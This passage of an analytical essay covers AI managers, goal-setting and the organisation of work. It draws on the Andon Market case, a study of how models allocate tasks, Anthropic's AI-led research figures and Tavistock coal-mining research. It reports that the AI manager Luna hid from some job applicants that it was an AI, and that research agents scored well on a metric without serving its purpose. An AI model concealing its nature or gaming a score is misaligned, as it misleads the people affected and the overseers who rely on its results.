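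Aghion and Tirole mention a similar idea from legal writing, that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they have fewer activities to oversee.

### Andon Market: the budget and the staff

The best-documented case of an AI manager taking part in a dismissal is at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs put under an AI manager called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to open a profitable shop there, with a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and picked the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

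Andon Labs owns the shop and employs the staff, so it has formal authority over everything, but Luna has real authority over most daily business. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna reports broken tools to "the Board" and raises strategic doubts with it.

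Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's AI-run businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). That is roughly true of the greeting cards, but people chose the lease, the budget and the instruction to make a profit. Luna told Sherwood News that whether it should have a stake in the business was "probably above my pay grade".

The staff had very little authority of either kind. According to The Next Web, two members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs in June. Customers pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks sorting out the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. An employee in that position is in a small moral crumple zone, because they have to face customers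 about a problem they can't fix.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It told some applicants that it was an AI only when they asked, and said that disclosing this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

On Simon's account, this is a serious omission. People who take a job agree to let someone direct them, and how much direction they will accept can depend on who gives it. An applicant who learned this only after starting could still quit, but might have turned down other work by then.

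### Andon Market: the dismissal

Luna also wrote the employee handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* reports that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Then the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An AI agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so it has to save older material and look it up again, and Luna didn't look up the handbook.

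One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Andon Labs complaining that this left the shop closed for hours.

Reports differ on how Luna reacted to the lateness. The Next Web describes months of warnings and extra training, while The Star says Luna routinely forgave it. IT之家's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in TIME, adds that other employees said Luna had told staff not to worry too much about being late. These accounts are compatible if the warnings were mild, but the lateness continued in any case.

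The same employee once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Barmann reports that Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, and that the employee bought them anyway. Another time the employee announced a trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Andon Labs had assigned Luna to direct the staff, but Barnard would say that these orders had no authority because the employee didn't accept them. The employee may have learned that ignoring Luna had no consequences.

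People at Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and at first proposed a more formal warning. According to IT之家, a member of the Andon Labs team then told it that people had already talked to the employee several times, without success. Luna then decided to dismiss the employee.

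Luna recommended handling the dismissal in a conversation, so a person had to do it, Pirate Wires (2026) reports. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Many reports date the dismissal to August 2026, when the news came out, but IT之家's summary puts it in July.

| Step | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and budget | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
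| Choosing whom to hire | Andon Labs | Luna |
| Writing the attendance rules | Andon Labs | Luna |
| Enforcing them | Luna, on the company's behalf | Mostly the employee, for months |
| Asking whether the employee should stay | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna, on the company's behalf | Luna, after a strong hint |
| Approving the dismissal and carrying it out | Andon Labs | Probably Andon Labs |

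The last two rows are debatable. Petersson said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and that this one was neither. If the staff would also have accepted a recommendation to keep the employee, then Luna really decided. But the people reviewing the recommendation already knew about the lateness and the failed conversations. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior makes her own choice without needing the subordinate's advice. Barmann thought the people behind the project seemed to have led Luna to its decision, and the wording of their question supports that.

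### Would another model have done the same?

Andon Labs published its own account on 14 August. As quoted in The Star, the company calls the dismissal a single event and "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". It also replayed the situation with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict and that weaker ones would have been more hesitant.

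This is some evidence that Luna's own judgement mattered. If the question alone had determined the answer, weaker models should have given it just as readily. But more advanced models may be better at working out what the person asking wants to hear. A more informative test would give the models the same months of lateness with no question from the staff and see which ones raised the problem.

Reports differ on which Anthropic model Luna was using. The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Star says Claude Opus 4.8. Luna seems more likely to have been using Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, because The Star's report draws directly on the company's August account. Sonnet 4.6 may have been an earlier choice. If Andon Labs switched models, the employee may have had a more lenient manager in spring than in summer, without anyone announcing a change of policy.

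Luna was also quick to fill the vacancy. According to Barmann, it recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

### Reactions, and the shop in December

Most coverage treated the dismissal as Luna's act. TIME's headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), is typical. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the firing to the shop's financial losses, which had other causes. Elish worried about people taking the blame for machines, but here the machine got much more attention than the people who raised the question, reviewed the answer and dismissed the employee.

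Andon Labs has been open about all of this. It guarantees the staff's pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, so a worker with a grievance knows which company to take it to. The Next Web doubts that an ordinary employer would be as careful.

The employees' views vary. One who had worked there part-time since the opening told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had", and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal didn't bother him because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange. He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. But Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that employees described having an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting". Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so each view may come from one or two of them. The same person could also find Luna easy to work for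 and still dislike answering to a machine.

Petersson doesn't expect Luna's leniency to last. He said that a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier, but that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". An upgrade that helps Luna manage better for the company could therefore be worse for the staff.

By August the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to IT之家. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows a tablet on the counter that lists Claude Fable 5.2 as Luna's current model and displays the figure $26,247.21. If that is the balance, the shop has lost about another $35,000 since August. The lease has more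 than two years left, and Andon Labs decides whether to put in more money.

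## Who sets the goals, and what reaches the person doing a piece

Andon Labs told Luna, the AI manager of its San Francisco shop, to make a profit, and left Luna to work out what that required of the staff. An owner can delegate a lot this way and still feel in charge of the goal, because a job has goals at several levels. Suppose a town council wants old people who live alone to be safe and well at home. It pays for home visits and puts an AI coordinator in charge of the visits.

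| Level | Example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Old people stay safe and well at home | Council |
| Measure | Share of planned visits that carers complete on time | AI coordinator |
| Subgoals | See 90 people a day, check their medicines, check that they have food | AI coordinator |
| Instruction | Arrive at 10:10, check the pill box, fill in the form, leave by 10:25 | AI coordinator |

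The measure is a number that stands in for the purpose, since nobody can measure safety and wellbeing directly. The subgoals are the results the coordinator treats as necessary along the way. The carer receives only the instruction.

Masters and colleagues propose much the same division for their Manager Agent. A person keeps control of the high-level objectives and oversight, while the agent runs the work from moment to moment. They describe this as a move from a human "in the loop", who has to step in for most critical decisions, to a human "on the loop", who supervises. But the agent may have to infer the owner's preferences, which can change during the job. The council's coordinator, for example, might well settle on punctuality because carers' phones already record it.

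The council still aims to keep people "safe and well", but that now means something like "seen briefly every day". A carer with 15 minutes per visit can see more people but can't sit down with someone who seems confused. Some councillors would have objected to this change if they had been asked to vote on it.

The council could choose the measure itself, which would help, but any measure still leaves decisions to the coordinator. If the council chose hospital admissions, for example, a coordinator could lower the figure by dropping the frailest people from the scheme.

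### How means become ends

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon described an organisation's goals as a chain of means and ends. Each link is an end for the links below it and a means to the link above. A carer checks the pill box so that a client takes her medicine, and the client takes it to stay well. Simon thought that in real organisations the connections between daily activities and final objectives are often obscure or incomplete. People can't reason through the whole chain every day, so they take the link just above them as given. That works as long as someone occasionally checks that each link still leads to the next.

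In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described the displacement of goals, in which people begin to follow a rule for its own sake, even where it defeats the purpose it was meant to serve. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor refused Balchen citizenship because he had been away on Byrd's expedition, which was American, and so hadn't lived in the country continuously for five years.

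Merton attributed this to the same things that make a bureaucracy reliable. Officials build careers by following the rules and come to take pride in them. An AI coordinator has no career, so this part of his explanation may not apply to it. If its instructions state the purpose of the work, it could even do better than an office of people, because it can rebuild the whole schedule overnight without anyone losing face.

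But it can reach the same result in another way. The council stated its purpose once, in a sentence, while the punctuality figure changes every few minutes and the coordinator checks every finished visit against it. The carer has only the instruction to go on. Masters and colleagues allow for workers who put their own tasks ahead of the overall objective. A carer who leaves a confused client at 10:25 because the next visit starts at 10:35 would fit this description without being selfish or careless.

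### What the measure leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who divides limited effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Paying for results on a measured task makes effort on it more rewarding. If that effort makes it harder to work on the other tasks, the worker does less of whatever the employer can't measure.

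Suppose a carer divides her effort between the checklist, which the coordinator can measure, and attention to the client, which it can't. Call these amounts t₁ and t₂. She likes the work enough to do a fair amount of both without any bonus. Her cost of effort is:

cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

The two squared terms mean that each task gets more tiring the more of it she does. The t₁t₂ term means that effort on one makes the other harder, and the last term is the satisfaction she gets from the job. If the coordinator pays a bonus of b for each unit of checklist effort, she does best by choosing:

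t₁ = 2 + 4b/3

t₂ = 2 − 2b/3

Suppose also that the visit is worth t₁ × t₂ to the client, because each kind of effort is worth little without the other.

| Bonus (b) | Checklist effort | Attention | Value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.25 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps. As the bonus increases further, the checklist figure keeps rising, but the value of the visits falls to nothing. A council that saw only the checklist figure would think each increase had worked.

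These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the two tasks competing. If talking to clients made the checklist easier, a bonus for the checklist would produce more of both. The problem can also be worse than in the table. Holmström and Milgrom show that the best bonus is zero when the tasks draw on a single pool of effort, the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker will put in a reasonable amount of effort without a bonus. This helps explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage for jobs whose results they could partly measure.

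The coordinator causes the same problem if it rewards carers who have better figures with more shifts instead of a bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest, as one remedy, putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This seems to suit an AI coordinator, which is already dividing up the work, but the coordinator would have to know that the unmeasured task existed. A task like "notice if she seems different from last week" never gets onto a list.

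### What a fragment hides

A carer who saw the same woman every day would probably notice that she was losing weight. If the coordinator sends whoever is nearest, she may be visited by five carers who have never seen her before. Each may report truthfully that she ate some of her lunch, but none of them can tell whether she has lost weight, and the form has no field for comparing her with how she looked before.

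Dividing a plan into pieces can prevent the people working on it from noticing a fault. Suppose anyone who reads the whole plan has a 10% chance of noticing the fault. If eight people read it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If each person sees only one piece and the fault lies in how the pieces fit together, the chance is zero, and adding more people who each see one piece doesn't raise it.

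The same goes for a plan that is working as its owner intends. One person accepts a small fee to photograph the front of a house. Another phones to ask when someone will be in to receive a parcel, and a third rents out a van for the afternoon. All three would refuse to help with a burglary, but none of them has reason to think they are helping with one. The photographer in the flat example was in a milder version of this position.

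Someone who sees only one piece of a project can still turn down work that is dangerous, badly paid or plainly illegal, because those problems are visible in the task itself.

### Bureaucracies and supply chains

People divided work this way long before AI, so it is hard to see what is new when an AI coordinator hides the purpose from its workers. A machinist who makes valves may not know whether they will end up in a dairy or a weapons plant. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on enriching uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them learned what the place was for from the news of the Hiroshima bombing.

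I think the biggest difference is in the middle of the organisation.

The Oak Ridge operators didn't know what the project was for, but the scientists and officers who had divided it up knew enough to object, and some did. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition failed, and Truman apparently never saw it.

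When an AI coordinates the work, the owner states a purpose and the workers see only fragments of the work. There may be no person who has read the plan that connects the two.

Dividing a job into small pieces takes managers' time, so companies mostly do it for work they repeat thousands of times, and people who do the same work for years tend to find out what it is for. An AI coordinator can divide a one-time job among strangers who never meet, which gives them less chance to find out.

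Some of the differences favour the AI system. It can keep a complete record of the plan, and it could easily explain the purpose to every worker, which a busy manager often won't do. The underlying model may also refuse a harmful job before any worker hears of it, though a client could get round that by splitting the job between several AI systems. But secrecy, which took fences and censors at Oak Ridge, can arise with an AI coordinator simply because nobody asked it to tell workers more.

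### The values in an allocation

A coordinator also makes value judgements when it decides who does what. In the study by Collins and colleagues, people and language models playing managers both gave up some accuracy for a worker's enjoyment.

The researchers wrote 315 "special projects", which varied in the human's accuracy minus the AI's (−35 to 35 points) and in the human's enjoyment compared with their usual task (−100 to 100). In the first study, 200 Americans recruited online each made 63 choices. In the second, another 600 did the same with projects labelled low, medium or high stakes. The researchers gave each of the 21 models every project 40 times.

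The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

P(human gets the project) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × accuracy difference + β₂ × enjoyment)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β₀ is a general lean towards the human or the AI. Dividing β₁ by β₂ gives an exchange rate, the points of enjoyment needed to make up for one point of accuracy. For people it was 3.46 when the stakes were unstated. With the stakes stated, it was:

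| Stakes | People's exchange rate | Enjoyment needed to offset a 10-point accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 |

Suppose the human would be 10 points less accurate on a project but would enjoy the work 40 points more than usual. Leaving aside β₀, people would tend to give the project to the human at low stakes and to the AI at high stakes, and would be about equally likely to choose either at medium stakes.

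People also cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant project than about giving them an enjoyable one. When no stakes were stated, the exchange rate was 3.01 for projects the worker would enjoy less than usual and 4.05 for projects they would enjoy more. Eighteen of the models also treated the two cases differently, but six of them gave more weight to the enjoyable projects.

The median gap between the low-stakes and high-stakes exchange rates was 3.2 for people and 18.1 for the models. At high stakes, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never let enjoyment outweigh accuracy. Nine of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure reasoned relatively less at high stakes than at low stakes. This may be because they decided the question from the high-stakes label alone.

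An owner who asks for accurate work has set a purpose and perhaps a measure, which are two of the four levels. Neither specifies the exchange rate, which determines how much a worker's enjoyment is worth. That rate comes from the model and applies at the level where the coordinator hands out tasks. The researchers wrote the stakes labels in this study, but a working coordinator may describe its own tasks and would then also be setting the stakes.

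Collins and colleagues quote Simon, who asked in 1973 whether there should be "a deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" to make work more rewarding. The word "deliberate" matters because a company may never have considered the trade-off between efficiency and rewarding work that comes with its model.

The study can't show how real managers behave. The participants had nothing at stake, and the instructions specified a different worker for each project, so they never had to consider whether someone might quit after several dull jobs in a row.

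### Who leads the research at Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude models run Luna, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published that September. The report also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

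Claude models did the rating. The scale builds on research organisation Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. (O*NET is the US government's database of occupations and what they involve.) Epoch AI called the list a first attempt and asked readers to point out missing tasks. Such gaps could matter a lot because they could make AI's share of the work look larger than it is. For example, if a researcher drops a bad idea while walking home, there may be no record for a model to rate.

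"Led" could mean anything from carrying out a plan to choosing what to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes three stages in an employee's career: beginners do a task that someone else has specified, more experienced people get a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By Anthropic's account, Claude could already do much of the second stage's work but still had large gaps in choosing goals. The most natural reading of "led, under human supervision" is therefore that Claude set the subgoals and wrote the instructions, while people mostly still decided the purpose and how to measure success.

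In one project described in the June post, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

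The result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys. The agents scored extremely well but did less to achieve the purpose of the work, which was to learn how to supervise powerful models. This isn't necessarily goal displacement, since plenty of human research works in a small setting and fails in a larger one. But it shows why it matters who writes the scoring rules and who checks afterwards whether a good score reflects progress toward the purpose.

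The line between the levels is also moving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that the models have better judgement overall, but it does suggest that they are improving at choosing subgoals.

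People may also set fewer of the lower-level goals as they get better at using AI. In a study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject.

It is harder to establish how much supervision people actually do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, counting only interactive use. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work. This is sensible, but supervisors then rely on another measure of the work instead of seeing it directly, and someone has to decide what the tool shows. One employee quoted in the June post described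 days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as they were a year earlier, with much of the increase due to AI's help. A task is well specified only once someone has decided what counts as success, so this estimate, too, mostly concerns the lower levels.

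It also doesn't check the 26% figure, which measures who leads the work, not how fast the models improve. Outsiders can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

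## Joint optimization and the coal-mining studies

Some of the most detailed evidence on what happens when a company divides a job into pieces comes from British coal mines around 1950. Engineers and managers divided the work without computers, but a miner on a mechanised coal face was in much the same position as the carer with 15 minutes per visit. He had one task and a number that his pay depended on, and other people did the rest of the job.

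Eric Trist, a psychologist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training there, described this position in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951). Sociotechnical research began with that article.

### From small teams to three shifts

Before mechanisation, a team of two or three men typically worked a short stretch of the coal face. They dug out the coal, loaded it and propped up the roof, and they often negotiated their own price with management. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy". Men who set a prop badly had to work under it themselves the next day.

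The longwall method replaced these short stretches with one long face that had a cutting machine and a conveyor belt. About 40 men worked the face in a 24-hour cycle. One shift cut under the coal and prepared it for blasting, the next shovelled it onto the conveyor, and a third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. The podcast *Talking About Organizations* points out that no person or team could see the whole task any more. Managers couldn't either, so the mines added layers of supervision.

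If the cutters leave a ledge of coal at the bottom of the face, the fillers, who shovel the coal, have to dig it out by hand. They run out of time and go home with coal still lying there. The next shift can't move the conveyor until someone clears the coal, so the face isn't ready when the cutters arrive. By then it is hard to say whose fault the delay is, and the men who might know have gone home.

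Small failures add up quickly in a chain like this. If a cycle has seven tasks and each goes smoothly on 95% of days, independently of the others, all seven go smoothly on only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of days. The longwall method needed nearly perfect work from everyone, in mines where roofs cracked and belts broke.

Trist and Bamforth interpreted much of the miners' behaviour as a defence against this strain. Some fillers formed small groups to help one another, but these groups left other men isolated and didn't last. Some men looked after themselves by keeping secrets and manoeuvring for the easier places. Shifts blamed one another for problems, which was easy because the accused shift was never there to answer. Men also took days off to recover. All of this made sense for the individual miner, but most of it made the next shift's job harder.

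The article relied on conversations with miners and managers and had no comparison group. The machines and the jobs had also changed at the same time, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the misery was an unavoidable result of mechanisation.

Trist and Bamforth already had a reason to doubt this. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Bamforth had gone back to the Yorkshire colliery where he once worked and found a new way of working in the Haighmoor seam. Better roof control had made short faces practical again, and the miners had proposed working them in groups that swapped jobs and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low and productivity was high.

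The regional board of the nationalised coal industry stopped the research there and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 article. By Trist's account, the board feared losing power to the groups. It also argued that the groups could never work on the longwall faces that produced most of the country's coal.

### Two ways to run a longwall

The board was wrong about that. Miners in County Durham were already running longwall faces as self-managing teams, an arrangement known locally as composite working. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from two chapters of their 1963 book, compares one of these composite units with a conventional one. Both worked the same seam, at neighbouring pits, and used the same cutting technology.

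The conventional unit had 38 men in 14 groups, each of which did one task and received its own pay. The composite unit had 41 men in a single team. They rotated tasks and shifts by a system they had designed and shared their pay equally. A man who finished his task early went on to whatever came next.

| Measure | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the normal cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
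| Cycles behind schedule when the fillers finished | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks of work without losing a cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Shifts missed for any reason | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Shifts missed with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

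The first row helps to explain most of the others. Trist and colleagues attributed only 7 of the 32 percentage points to unavoidable causes. The other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Cutters were paid by the yard, so they didn't worry about leaving coal for someone else to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to the men who would later take out their roof supports. Those men, the pullers, left the old supports lying in the path of the cutting machine.

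The pullers were the worst affected, spending 62% of their time outside their main task. Much of that time went to shovelling the 11% of the coal that the fillers typically left behind. But the groups rarely objected to the extra work, because management paid for it. The conventional unit's price list had 170 items in one quarter, whereas the composite unit's had seven.

When the conventional unit fell behind, only management could respond, usually by sending in more men. When a composite team fell behind, it worked faster or did the most urgent tasks first and left the rest for later, and it never needed reinforcements.

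Managers had considered the conventional unit "very normal", and at first they didn't believe that how they had organised the men could be causing the trouble. On the composite unit, the deputies, or first-line supervisors, no longer had to argue over pay or chase delays. This gave them more time for safety, though several felt that their jobs had vanished. The colliery manager said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

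### How much the comparison proves

The two Durham teams used the same machinery, so the composite team's better results can't be credited to a better cutting machine. Engineers at the time designed whatever organisation a machine seemed to require, and most people accepted this as a technical necessity. But the two teams were organised very differently, so the machinery can't have required either form of organisation.

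The size of the benefit is harder to determine. The composite team produced 51% more coal per man, but it had 26 inches of coal to work, while the conventional team had 21. The composite team's coal also had more stone mixed in, which slowed the team down. The researchers therefore compared each team's output with an estimate of what that team could have produced.

The conventional unit also had worse haulage, the system that carries coal away from the face. Adjusting fully for this raises its score from 67% to 78% of potential. The full adjustment may be too generous, because some of the haulage trouble came from managers taking men off maintenance to help at faces that had fallen behind. On these figures, the composite team did between 22% and 42% better than the conventional one, relative to what each could have achieved.

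Trist later wrote that output was 25% higher than on a face "similar in every respect" except its organisation. The 25% is within that range, but the description is too strong because the faces also differed in coal, haulage and pay. Up to 42% of a composite miner's possible earnings depended on the whole team's output, while each conventional group earned money from its own task and from clearing up after the others. The composite men had also chosen their own teammates, and they may have left out the least reliable.

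The study also compared only one unit of each kind. Trist and colleagues accepted that the better conventional units would outperform the worse composite ones, and claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size. That seems right to me, and the gaps in delays and absence were large enough that the direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Two teams on the same pay

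The researchers also compared the composite team with a neighboring one that had the same machines, haulage and pay agreement. The men in both teams had several skills and had chosen their own teammates. But most men in the second team had settled into one task and one workplace, while those in the first kept rotating.

The rotating team got 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or about 20 to 30 tons a week. It missed 8% of shifts, compared with 10% for the settled team and 12% for the pit as a whole.

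The difference in absence grew when conditions got worse. In the last five months, the seam had less coal and more stone, so the men had more to shift in less time. One-day absences doubled in the settled team but hardly changed in the rotating one.

The researchers traced this to how the teams handled delays. Each shift in the settled team tried to clear any inherited delay before going home, even when the next shift could have cleared it more easily. The rotating men had worked all the shifts and knew what each could manage, so they spread a delay over two or three shifts. They also swapped places less often when the work became dangerous, and kept the least experienced men away from the most critical jobs.

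This comparison is a cleaner test than the first because the teams were on the same pay, so pay can't explain the difference between them. But the gap in output is also much smaller than the 17 to 28 points in the first comparison. The result shows that rotation helped a team that was already managing itself. We don't know how much of the larger gap came from self-management and how much from shared pay, because nobody tried conventional jobs with a shared bonus.

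### Choosing the machine and the organisation together

Trist and his colleagues concluded that the machine and the organisation of work must be optimized jointly, because the best of each, chosen alone, may fit together badly. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, still treat joint optimization as the theory's central goal.

Suppose a factory can buy one of two machines. Machine A is faster, but a small fault stops everything until a specialist arrives. Machine B is slower, but the people who run it can usually fix it themselves. The table gives each machine's daily output.

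| Machine | Undisturbed | With fragmented jobs | With a self-managing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 88 |

An engineer who tests the machines undisturbed will buy A. The factory can then produce at most 75, by setting up a self-managing team. If the factory instead compares all four combinations of machine and organisation, it will choose B with a self-managing team and produce 88.

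More generally, let y(m, o) be the output of machine m under organisation o. Joint optimization means choosing the pair of m and o with the largest y. Choosing the machine first limits the search to pairs that include that machine, so the resulting output can equal the joint optimum but never exceed it.

Managers at the factory with machine A might never discover their mistake, because they would see output rise from 60 to 75 when they introduced the team and conclude that they had solved the problem.

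In this example, the team does better with either machine, so a factory that chose the organisation first would also reach 88. With other numbers, fragmented jobs could suit one machine and a team the other, and neither order of choosing would reliably find the best combination. A real factory would also have to weigh output against other results, such as job satisfaction, which Trist treated as an outcome alongside economic performance.

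The main Durham comparison covers only one row of a table like this, because both units used the same technology. It is good evidence that a machine's output depends on how people are organised around it, but it doesn't show that a different machine would have suited the self-managing team better. The Haighmoor seam came closer to a joint choice, since the short faces and the groups were introduced together, but the board ended that research early.

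### The principles that followed

Researchers turned these findings into advice on workplace design. *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976), by the British social scientist Albert Cherns, contains the best-known list. Two of his principles apply directly to work at the coal face.

The first is to control problems as close as possible to where they arise. Cherns called such a problem a variance, meaning an unplanned event that affects the result. A cutter can avoid leaving a ledge of coal with little effort, but a filler needs much more effort to dig it out, and once it has delayed the next day's cutting, a manager has to deal with it. On the conventional unit, the lowest-ranking official responsible for the whole cycle was three ranks above the coal face. Cherns also criticised factories with separate inspection departments, because the inspectors find faults after the people who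 could have prevented them have moved on.

The second principle, which Cherns called minimal critical specification, is to specify no more than is essential. A designer often has to be precise about what people must achieve, but seldom about how they do it. In Durham, the equipment that lifted coal to the surface ran only on certain shifts, so management had to say when the coal should be ready, but not which man should shovel it. Each extra instruction removes a possible response to a problem that the designer didn't foresee.

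Cherns also wanted information to go first to the people who can act on it, and he wanted pay to reward the behaviour the design needs. A company that relies on teamwork but pays each person separately discourages that teamwork, much as the conventional mine's pay system discouraged cooperation among its 14 groups.

Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist who worked with Trist, described two ways for an organisation to get the spare capacity it needs to cope with the unexpected. Redundancy of parts means keeping spare parts that each do one thing. Redundancy of functions means giving each part several functions, so that it can take over from another.

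Suppose a job has four tasks, each of which needs one person, and everyone has a 10% chance of being absent on a given day.

| Staff | Number of people | Chance that every task is covered |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist per task | 4 | 66% |
| Two specialists per task | 8 | 96% |
| People who can do all four tasks | 5 | 92% |
| People who can do all four tasks | 6 | 98% |

Six people with several skills cover the work more reliably than eight specialists, because any of them can fill any gap. But someone has to train them, and they have to practise tasks they seldom do. The training needn't be complete to be useful. Every man in the two composite teams could fill, drill, pull and do the stonework, but only half to two-thirds could operate the cutting machine.

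Redundancy of parts makes more sense when replacements are cheap and someone else bears the cost of keeping them idle. RentAHuman has a large supply of replacements, with hundreds of thousands of profiles, most of them without work.

### Kelly's objections

The strongest criticism came from John Kelly, a British researcher on work and trade unions. In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978), he re-examined the case studies behind the theory and argued that the groups' autonomy was limited and served particular economic objectives. In *Job redesign* (1979), he extended the argument to other attempts to make work more interesting. For most employees, he credited the improvements to pay, control, better methods and the elimination of labour. He also thought that redesigned jobs had more in common with Taylor's scientific management than their supporters admitted, and that they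 made employees work harder and led to job losses.

Much in the Durham study supports him on autonomy. The miners decided who did what, but management decided how much coal it wanted and how to mine it. It planned for the two composite teams to produce half of the pit's output with a fifth of its face workers. When the seam got thinner, management told the men to cut deeper to keep production up, and they couldn't refuse the extra work. Each filler ended up handling 17.5 tons a shift. The men's bonus was based only on the coal they extracted, not the stone, so they were working harder for less.

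Still, limited autonomy can be valuable. Being able to choose workmates, swap shifts and decide how to deal with a delay would probably matter a lot to someone who works underground every day. Trist reports that only one man left the composite faces in two years, at a time when the mines had trouble keeping people.

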